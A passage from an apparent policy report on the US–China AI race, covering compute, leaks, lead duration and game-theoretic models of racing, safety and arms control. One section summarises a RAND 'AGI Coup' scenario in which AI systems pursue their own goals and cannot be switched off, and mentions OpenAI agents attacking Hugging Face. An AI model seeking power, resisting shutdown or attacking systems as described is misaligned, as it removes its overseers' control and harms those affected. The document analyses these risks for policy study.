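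A copied model still needs chips to run on, and RAND suggests that a follower without enough compute might fail to catch up even if it can reproduce the leader's models. A country with far more compute than its rivals can therefore tolerate some leaks, because it can run more copies of the same model and start on the next one sooner. The US rule on rented chips partly limits rivals' access to compute. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a data centre is used to train models for Chinese companies, so an intermediary cannot avoid it by training a model abroad and handing it over.

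### Being first brings a lasting advantage

RAND's scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" assumes that a technological lead brings geopolitical power. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is true of AI, because a fast follower (a country that matches an advance soon after the leader makes it) might get most of the benefits. Their historical parallels support both views. For example, the United States developed the internet and spread it first among its allies, which gave it early profits and influence over the rules, but eventually everyone had the internet.

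Automated AI research is the main reason to expect AI to be different from other technologies. Anthropic argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better models, which then take over more of the research. In his Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that AI that can rapidly improve itself could leave smaller AI powers permanently behind, though he also expects unforeseen bottlenecks.

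But this kind of compounding does not by itself make a lead longer in months. Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how good a country's AI already is. If *x* is its level of ability, then

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*).

A follower that obeys the same equation and is *L* months behind will reach every level *L* months after the leader, however steeply *f* rises. But the difference in ability at any given moment grows. If AI triples the speed of research, which is the threshold in CFG's question about automated research, and the leader gets there seven months before its rival, the leader does 21 months' worth of work at the old pace during those seven months. Once the rival has the same tools, it is still seven months behind, but each of those months now contains three times as much progress.

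The lag itself grows only if the leader gets through each stage faster than its rival later does, perhaps because it has more chips. If the leader is *r* times as fast, the follower takes *r* months to repeat each month of the leader's progress. If *r* is 1.5, a seven-month lag would grow to 13 months by the time the follower had repeated one year of the leader's work. If the follower can learn from the leader, *r* falls and may drop below one, which would shrink the lag.

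So far, the measured lags show little sign of such a widening. The lag of open-weight models has grown slightly on Epoch's index but shrunk on AISI's cyber tests, and the 2026 estimates of Chinese models' lag include some above the earlier average and some below it. These figures aren't conclusive, because distillation and rented chips may have hidden a growing American advantage, and AI has only recently begun to do a substantial part of the research. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses new models for research, which suggests that it expects the effect to matter.

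Even if the leader pulls far ahead for a while, it still has to turn better AI into wealth or military power. CNAS argues that this would not happen automatically, because AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the rival can use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with a much stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear power.

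If Fearon is right, a lead in AI could bring great wealth and influence but not the power to dictate terms to Beijing. But his argument is about deterrence between nuclear powers, so it gives little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. He also worries that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a danger that a national lead would not remove.

Political leaders' beliefs may matter more than whose assumptions are right. The scenario in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" requires only that Beijing expect an American lead to last. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a country might attack because it fears a disarming first strike, even if one is technically impossible.

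### The leader can control its own systems

"The New '90s" assumes that American developers solve alignment well enough for the government to rely on AGI. If they do not, the leading country is only the first to run a system it cannot control. RAND explores this failure in "The AGI Coup", where the AI systems pursue their own goals and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

RAND bases this scenario partly on evidence that AI systems can learn unintended goals and on theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power. Human supervisors may not notice, because people tend to defer to automated judgements, especially when they have to decide quickly or cannot easily check the answer.

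Developers hope that AI will help to design and supervise its successors, but mistakes could then build up from one generation to the next. Suppose that each generation has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw and that nobody ever finds one. The chance of at least one flaw after ten generations is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

The 5 percent figure is made up for illustration, and good testing would catch some of the flaws. Automated research makes this problem more urgent, because a leader whose AI works faster builds more generations of AI before anyone has had time to study the first.

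For a complete takeover, the AI systems would also have to cooperate with one another on a larger scale than any experiment has shown, and then defeat governments trying to stop them. RAND says this possibility is hard to assess and does not try to explain how it would happen.

Smaller failures have already happened, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One incident does not establish a pattern, but it fits the idea that the leader encounters new dangers first.

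A follower that is seven months behind might even benefit from the lag, because it can learn from the leader's accidents before its own models reach the same level. That works only if the leader reports what went wrong and the damage stays in the leader's country. Damage from an attack over the internet is unlikely to stay there. For this reason, some strategists do not treat winning the race as the goal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster first.

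### Each government acts as a single player

Root's mathematical model treats each country as one player. "The Corked Bottle" makes a similar simplification, because governments can secretly break a treaty only if they have firm control over their developers.

That is a doubtful description of the United States. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. Private companies also understand their models better than regulators do. During a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while the company's model, Claude, was supporting American military operations in Iran.

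Chip policy shows how many people can be involved in a national decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Trump allowed H200 sales. Ten months after the Commerce Department wrote the rules for those sales, it issued the rule on rented chips. Its announcement described the new rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council at their direction, and WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split within the government. By then Huang had left Nvidia, and the company stopped shipping chips that it still had permission to sell. Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that its chairman was using his powers under export law to publish the licence records.

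China fits the assumption better. Segal argues that the Communist Party is clearly in charge of its technology companies and that this stable relationship gives China an advantage. The H200 episode partly supports him. Chinese companies wanted American chips, Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese ones, and Beijing largely prevailed. But a government that can overrule its companies can also make serious mistakes on their behalf, and the companies may have lost a year of computing power.

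The United States and China both need things that other countries control. RAND notes that the United States cannot cut off China's chip supply by itself, because the supply chain runs through allies. If those allies decide that the controls cost them too much, the coalition in RAND's most hopeful scenario breaks up.

Countries that host data centres have influence too. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. If Chinese companies could rent the 10 percent in other countries, their computing power would rise by two thirds. Washington now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, and has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has announced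 that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use. That will make the American rule easier to enforce, though another host country might profit more from ignoring evasion.

Some writers want to bring companies into any agreement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would set standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. The cartel would include the companies that build the models, but it would also give the largest ones a way to keep smaller ones out.

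### Which scenarios need which assumptions

The scenarios in which the United States stays comfortably ahead require all five assumptions to hold. Near parity is still possible if several of them fail. In the table, "must fail" means that the scenario happens only if the assumption is wrong, and "believed" means that leaders have to act as if the assumption were true, whether or not it is.

| Scenario | Compute decides who leads | The leader keeps what it builds | Being first lasts | The leader controls its systems | Governments act as single players |
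|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, and allies must stay united |
| Cold War 2 | Needed, to keep other countries out | Not needed | Believed | Needed | Needed |
| The Wild Frontier | Must fail | Must fail | Must fail | Not needed | Must fail |
| The Corked Bottle | Needed, to keep small groups out | Needed | Believed | Governments must doubt it | Needed |
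| The New '90s | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, for deployment | Needed | Needed |
| The AGI Coup | Needed, to keep development in a few companies | Not needed | Believed | Must fail | Not needed |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Needed | Needed | Believed | Not needed | Needed |
| Anthropic: the United States far ahead | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, and allies must stay united |
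| Anthropic: China close behind | Not needed | Must fail | Must fail | Needed | Needed, for China |
| *AI 2027*: the race continues | Not needed | Must fail | Believed | Must fail | Not needed |
| *AI 2027*: the committee slows down | Needed | Must fail | Believed | Needed | Needed, for the United States |

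## How a lead changes the incentives to cooperate

A country with a lead can spend the time on safety, press its rival for concessions, or carry on regardless of the rival. The rival may give up, cut corners to catch up, or try to wreck the leader's project. People who agree that the United States is seven months ahead can therefore disagree about whether that lead helps or hinders a deal with China, and about whether a 17-month lead would be better.

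### Arguments for a large lead and for parity

Supporters of a large lead argue that it gives the leader leverage and time. The leader can offer or withhold things the follower needs, which is how Anthropic expects Washington to win Beijing's cooperation. It can also spend several months testing and fixing its models and still finish first. The argument about time doesn't depend on any agreement, so it is a case for safety without cooperation.

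A country that is far ahead in AI has the leverage to demand good terms because it does not need the follower, but for the same reason it gains little from a deal that slows it down. In RAND's "The New '90s", for example, nobody negotiates. Anyone who expects leverage to produce safety cooperation has to explain why the leader would use it for that purpose.

When two countries are nearly level, either could lose, so both have a reason to want limits. Both also have a reason to hurry, because saving a few weeks on testing might decide who is first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to hurry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testers usually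 had between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change. If they explained all of it, he argues, companies would fix more known faults before release, yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

Brundage's examples all come from competition among American-owned companies. They are good evidence that close rivals skimp on testing, but not that a longer lead over China would stop them from doing so.

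### How a lead can pay for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about time into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

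A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

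*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it by taking fewer. A longer lead allows more precautions, and if the lead shrinks to zero, the leader takes none. Halving the enmity between the teams increases safety as much as doubling the lead.

Suppose, for illustration, that dropping every precaution would bring a country's AI forward by a year. A seven-month lead is then Δ = 7/12, or about 0.58. The leader runs a 42 percent risk of disaster at *e* = 1, but at *e* = 0.5 its lead is large enough for complete safety.

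The result supports a large lead, but only under the model's simple assumptions. Capabilities are fixed before the race starts, so the follower cannot catch up through research, and nobody can negotiate or commit sabotage. The number of teams also affects the risk. If *e* is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. American companies are in a race with several teams, no matter how far behind China is.

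### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities increased the danger. A team that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. With two teams and the same values as before, the average risk is 50 percent when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67 percent when each knows both.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same collection as Brundage's, argues for more openness. She says the greatest danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She builds on political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot distinguish a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones assumes the worst and responds in kind. A fast race that both sides can observe might therefore be safer than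 a slow, secret one. She adds that governments could use AGI to simulate crises and see how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of training runs, though not the models themselves. But countries in a hurry have good reason to hide this information, and Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive may lose out. She also places AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, by contrast, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and openness is the only part of her advice they can still follow.

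Information can calm a race or intensify it, depending partly on what countries learn. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) draws on earlier models to describe both effects. A country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In the paper's own model, publishing everyone's capabilities is usually safer than letting each side know only its own, except in races where a very small advantage is enough to win. Armstrong's model is an extreme case of this exception because the highest score always wins.

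The United States and China do not have good information about the gap between them in frontier AI, since estimates from 2026 tests differ by several months. Each government can therefore find a credible estimate that supports its worst fears.

### The follower that cuts corners

In Armstrong's model, the follower is harmless once the leader is far enough ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, gives the follower a larger role and finds that a gap between competitors can be more dangerous than a tie.

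Two countries compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may advance one level in each round. It also decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to deploy, up to the limit of its knowledge. A version at that limit is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster than a version one level below it. At level 3 the technology is safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and disaster −1, with *e* between 0 and 1, so both countries would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

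A country at level 1 has to work at the limit of its knowledge to deploy anything. At level 2 it could achieve the same performance much more safely, so catching up can make a country more careful. The follower's behavior depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the crude technology it already has.

| Enmity × effectiveness | What the follower does | Which is riskier |
|---|---|---|
| High | Deploys at once, at the limit of its knowledge | A gap |
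| Medium | Waits until it has caught up; then both deploy | A tie |
| Very low | Waits until the technology is safe, as the leader does | Neither |

*Safety Not Guaranteed* proves this pattern for certain ranges of the other parameters, and its calculations suggest that the pattern holds more widely. The paper compares the dangerous follower to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cutting a corner. A runner who is further back gives up, and one who is level has less need to cheat. The paper therefore offers some support for both a very large lead and parity, and warns against leads in between.

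In 2026, China is a few months behind and has strong models of its own, so it looks more like the capable follower than the hopeless one. The comparison is loose, because a step between knowledge levels doesn't correspond to a set number of months. Still, it suggests that lengthening the American lead could raise the risk before lowering it. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should try to widen or narrow the gap. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, because more enmity never lowers the risk.

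Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both countries always deploy at their limit if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster each time. Above about 20 percent, both hold back while one is behind. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall danger. When enmity is high, the countries may deploy anyway, in which case the same research would help. If the United States published some of its alignment research, as some have proposed, a small safety improvement might do the most good between bitter rivals, while more cautious countries might be better off waiting for a large one.

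### The threat of sabotage

A follower that cannot win might try to stop the leader from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this idea, which they called mutually assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. They argued that any country making an aggressive bid for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, by secretly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its data centres, and that no country would therefore make the attempt.

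If this argument is right, a large lead is worth less than it seems, and a follower keeps its bargaining power however far behind it falls. The leader would have to accept limits or have its data centres destroyed.

RAND examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the idea useful but the threat not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. The threat will not persuade the leader to negotiate if the leader does not believe it. Still, a desperate government might try sabotage even if it would probably fail, and a failed attempt could start a crisis and would leave the two countries more hostile than before.

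In the collection edited for Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller sets out three ways for a leader to avert an attack. It can harden and hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by using openness or shared technology to make the existing situation more attractive. It is hard to threaten retaliation if nobody can tell who was responsible, and a sabotaged training run may look like an ordinary failure. Reassurance avoids that problem, but it requires the leader to give something up when it feels strongest.

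In Root's game, where sabotage is the hostile move, shared dangers can make cooperation possible, but the length of a lead plays no part.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Root found that repeating the game made rivalry worse. Another RAND model, in which the hostile move is to accelerate development, leaves more room for repetition to help. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so receives a payoff of *A* while the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the shared danger.

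Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline therefore improves its chance by 0.5 − *x* if it accelerates, and this is worth doing when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

In that case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, each country prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. But if the rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* either way, so accelerating is always the better reply. A game in which players do best by matching each other, and one match is better for both, is called a coordination game. With these payoffs, it is also called a stag hunt.

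For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate the shared cost at less than 16, and in a coordination game if they estimate it at more than 16.

The two countries in this model are identical, so neither has a lead, and Abraham and colleagues list unequal rivals as an extension still to be done. In a rough version of that extension, the leader has a 90 percent chance of being first if both keep to the baseline. Accelerating can add at most ten points, worth 0.1 × 80 = 8, so a shared cost of 10 would deter the leader, though not a country at parity. The leader gains less from accelerating because it already expects to win. The follower could gain more. If accelerating raised its chance from 10 to 30 percent, the gain would be 0.2 × 80 = 16, which exceeds the shared cost, so it would accelerate.

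The RAND team also let the game run for many rounds. Let *k* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let *C* be what each country earns per round from ordinary AI when both keep to the baseline, and *F* what a country earns by accelerating alone. Joint restraint is then stable if

[(1 − *k*)/*k*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With the numbers above and a shared cost of 6, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, caution must yield at least 1.1 more per round than haste; if the chance is 50 percent, it must yield at least 10 more. Caution is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, but in a prisoner's dilemma it must still yield more than haste in the meantime. That seems unlikely for companies that win customers by releasing better models first.

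The condition for cooperation is easier to meet if each country threatens to respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as each country is better off per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

In 2026 a critic of the arms-race argument replied that, given how bad a catastrophe would be, the AI race is probably not a prisoner's dilemma at all. The choice in this version is between building superintelligence and pausing. If both countries pause, each gets 0. A country that builds alone gains *W* if its AI does what it should, but with probability *d* the AI escapes control and everyone loses *D*. Building alone is better than a joint pause only if

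(1 − *d*)*W* > *dD*, or *d* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing is or on the odds of winning a two-sided race, so the size of the lead does not affect whether a joint pause is stable.

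This seems to contradict the RAND result, in which the gap between winning and losing is central, but the two analyses assume different kinds of restraint. In the RAND model, countries limit how fast they develop AI, and one of them still wins. The reply assumes they stop development, so neither can lose while both comply. A halt is stricter than a slowdown, but it removes one of the main reasons to cheat. That helps only if governments think the halt will last.

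In a coordination game, two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither trusts the other. A paper quoted in RAND's newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation would leave both countries better placed to avoid the worst outcomes but will not come about by itself. It calls for the two governments to start careful diplomacy at once, before anyone has AGI.

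### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, models a deal between unequal countries in which each gives something different. None of the models discussed so far includes such a deal. In each round, the two countries decide whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to "transformative AI", which brings a lasting benefit to the country that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other.

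Under the deal, the follower stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the race begins again.

In one example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the follower prefers to race because it might overtake. If the gap is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the follower. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when transformative AI is very important and ordinary advances are valuable enough that the follower would never drop out on its own. If ordinary advances bring little, a follower far enough behind does drop out.

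Paying the follower in cash would not work as well as sharing technology. As the gap grew, the leader would have less reason to keep paying, and the follower, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower strong enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the bargain.

Of the results from these models, this one most directly addresses how large a lead should be for cooperation, and it shows that a lead can be too short or too long. The exact gap of two results from the numbers chosen for the model, and nobody can say how many months it represents. The result points to a policy nearly the reverse of Anthropic's, in which the leader would deliberately keep the follower from falling too far behind. The United States would also have to offer something China wants, and Beijing's reluctance to accept Nvidia's older H200 chips suggests that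 older technology may not be enough.

### An illustrative example

A simple game can show how a lead and the risk of disaster together affect the incentive to race. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. For each country, winning is worth 80, losing 10 and joint restraint 50. A disaster is worth −100 to both. The chance of disaster is *q* if one country races and *p* if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, *w* is a country's chance of being first if there is no disaster. Each country's payoff is as follows.

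| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 | 10 − 110*q* |
| **Race** | 80 − 180*q* | (1 − *p*)(10 + 70*w*) − 100*p* |

At the lower of two levels of danger, *q* is 5 percent and *p* is 20 percent, and at the higher level, *q* is 20 percent and *p* is 35 percent. The leader's chance of winning is either 50 percent (parity) or 90 percent.

| Danger and lead | Race alone | Hold back against a racer | Both race: leader | Both race: follower |
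|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, parity | 71 | 4.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Lower, large lead | 71 | 4.5 | 38.4 | −6.4 |
| Higher, parity | 44 | −12 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Higher, large lead | 44 | −12 | 12.5 | −24.0 |

When neither country leads and the danger is at the lower level, the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 16, although both would prefer the 50 from joint restraint. An agreement that let each check the other's compliance would be worth a lot to both.

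With a large lead and the lower danger, the follower does better to stop (4.5) than to keep racing (−6.4). The leader then gets 71 from racing alone, so it no longer has a reason to accept a deal worth 50. But the lead also cuts the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent, so the number of agreements would be a poor measure of whether the world had become safer.

A deal is still possible if the follower compensates the leader. Joint restraint is worth 100 in total, compared with only 75.5 for the leader's solo race. If the follower could transfer 22 of its 50, the leader would have 72 and the follower 28, and both would gain. Leverage in this sense is real, but the follower would have to give up nearly half its share. Salib's view that China would never accept permanent second place suggests that Beijing might refuse.

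With the higher danger at parity, a country that races alone gets 44, less than the 50 it gets if both hold back, so neither wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. If they do not trust each other, both race and get −5.8, because holding back while the other races is even worse.

At the higher level of danger, a large lead makes restraint more secure, although it made a deal unattractive at the lower level. The follower now does better by holding back, whatever the leader does. Knowing this, the leader also holds back, because doing so gives it a payoff of 50 instead of 44. Joint restraint is therefore the only equilibrium.

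In this game, a longer lead never brings about joint restraint when the danger is low, but joint restraint becomes possible at any lead if both governments believe the danger is greater. Suppose the countries are level, and one government believes the lower danger figures while the other believes the higher ones. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one then races too, because by its own estimates racing yields −5.8 and restraint yields −12.

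### Changing the numbers

Racing alone stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 17 percent, because 80 − 180*q* then falls below 50. This threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 70, it would drop to under 6 percent, and if restraint were worth 30, it would rise to 28 percent. If a disaster were ten times as bad, a risk of 3 percent would be enough. A government that thinks AI will soon cure diseases will value waiting less than one content with the world as it is, even if the two agree on every risk.

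Preparing for disasters also changes the threshold. Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy relies partly on making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If better preparation halved the harm from a disaster to 50, the threshold would rise from 17 to 23 percent, and a country might race where it would once have held back. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect for safer technology. Resilience can therefore weaken restraint, though this is not a reason to stay unprepared.

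The result that a leader loses interest in a deal holds only if the follower stops racing. With the lower danger, the follower stops only if its chance of winning is below about 29 percent. At 30 percent it still races, so the leader expects only 27 and would gladly accept a deal worth 50. The leader's interest in a deal therefore disappears suddenly when the follower gives up, rather than fading gradually as the lead grows.

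The incentives also depend on how much the follower dislikes losing. If losing were worth −50 instead of 10, a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning would keep racing, since it expects −49.6 from racing and −52.5 from stopping. The leader would then expect 33.6 from the race and would again prefer a deal. A follower that seems unable to accept defeat can get a better deal, which gives both governments a reason to exaggerate their fear of losing.

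Sabotage has a similar effect. Suppose that a successful attack would leave the leader with nothing. At a 30 percent chance of success, the leader's expected value falls from 71 to 49.7, just below the value of the deal. At 10 percent, the leader would still expect about 64 and carry on. Whether a large lead leaves any room for bargaining therefore depends partly on whether sabotage is a credible threat, which is disputed.

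### If China were ahead

The leader in the example could be either country. If China had the 90 percent chance, the United States would get 4.5 for stopping and −6.4 for racing, so on these numbers it would stop. Few people in Washington would expect that, and CNAS wants the government to prepare for theft instead.

A more realistic version would give the two countries different payoffs. Suppose the danger is at the lower level, and Washington values defeat at −50 while Beijing values it at 10. If the United States led, China would drop out and Washington would see no need for a deal. If China led, the United States would keep racing, and Beijing would prefer joint restraint, worth 50, to a race with an expected value of 38.4. On these assumptions, a Chinese lead would be better for cooperation than an American one. But the assumptions are guesses, and swapping the two countries' values would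 reverse the result, so much depends on how each country values defeat, which nobody has measured.

The danger may also depend on who is ahead. Many supporters of an American lead believe that American developers are more careful, so *q* would be lower if the United States led. The evidence on refusals and published safety tests gives that belief some support. But this argument depends on the leader's safety practice, so it gives little reason to favor a large lead for a careless country. If leverage alone were enough to justify a lead, these supporters would have to accept that a large Chinese lead would also make cooperation more likely.

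The two countries also have different tools. The United States can withhold chips from China if it leads. It would keep this means of slowing China down without sabotage even if China led, because China's chip supply would still run through the United States and its allies.

Finally, CNAS's view of Chinese priorities suggests that Beijing may care less than Washington about winning. If Beijing valued winning at 60 instead of 80, it would prefer joint restraint to racing alone whenever it put the risk *q* above about 6 percent. Washington's threshold would still be 17 percent.

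## What arms control and the US–China talks show

Nobody has measured how much Washington or Beijing would mind losing, but the historical record shows what rivals agreed to under different balances of power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1946, had far more of them than the Soviet Union in 1963, and was roughly level with it by 1972. American and Chinese officials have also been talking about AI since 2024, while estimates of how far China trails have ranged from about three to 14 months.

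### Monopoly, superiority and parity

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and its inspectors could enter any country. No country that broke the rules could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. Neither side gave way, and by the end of the year the plan was effectively dead.

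The United States could hardly have had more leverage, but it was asking the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Stalin built a bomb instead, and the Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Soviet spies had obtained the design from the American project. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date, so the United States had overestimated its lead.

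The failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't prove that a monopoly rules out agreement, because Stalin might have refused inspections whatever the balance of power. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from the plan that even radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that the support may be shallow or cynical, and that secrecy is likely to hinder such schemes.

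By 1963 the United States had roughly seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to war, and messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

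Underground tests stayed legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check a ban. The Soviets offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. They settled for banning only the kinds of tests each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty did little to constrain the United States, which was in the lead and conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

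In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first agreements to limit the weapons themselves. One treaty restricted defences against missiles. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the lower number because it had more bombers and more warheads. Judging the two sides to be near parity therefore meant weighing different kinds of strength against each other, as it does when one country has the best AI model and another has the best model that anyone can download.

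SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States was ahead in putting several on one missile. John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration used the talks partly to slow the Soviet build-up while it pursued America's technological advantage. Parity made a deal possible, but both countries kept competing in areas the deal did not limit.

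### What parity, crises and verification contributed

There are too few cases to separate the effect of the balance of power from the effects of everything else that changed between 1946 and 1972. Still, the agreements reached when the two sides were unequal left the balance largely unchanged. A hotline did not require either side to give up weapons, whereas the Soviet Union would have found it hard to accept a freeze on missiles while it was far behind.

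China takes the same position on nuclear weapons today. It has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But at the three countries' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, China joined the other two in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China was willing to discuss the danger but not to accept limits from a weaker position. If it takes the same view of AI, a larger American lead would make limits on development harder to agree, but the lower steps of cooperation would still be possible.

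Fear of the other side's weapons may matter more for arms control than equal numbers. The Soviet Union could not have attacked an American city with a nuclear weapon in 1946. In 1963 it still had far fewer warheads than the United States, but it could have destroyed several cities, so both governments had something to lose from a misunderstanding.

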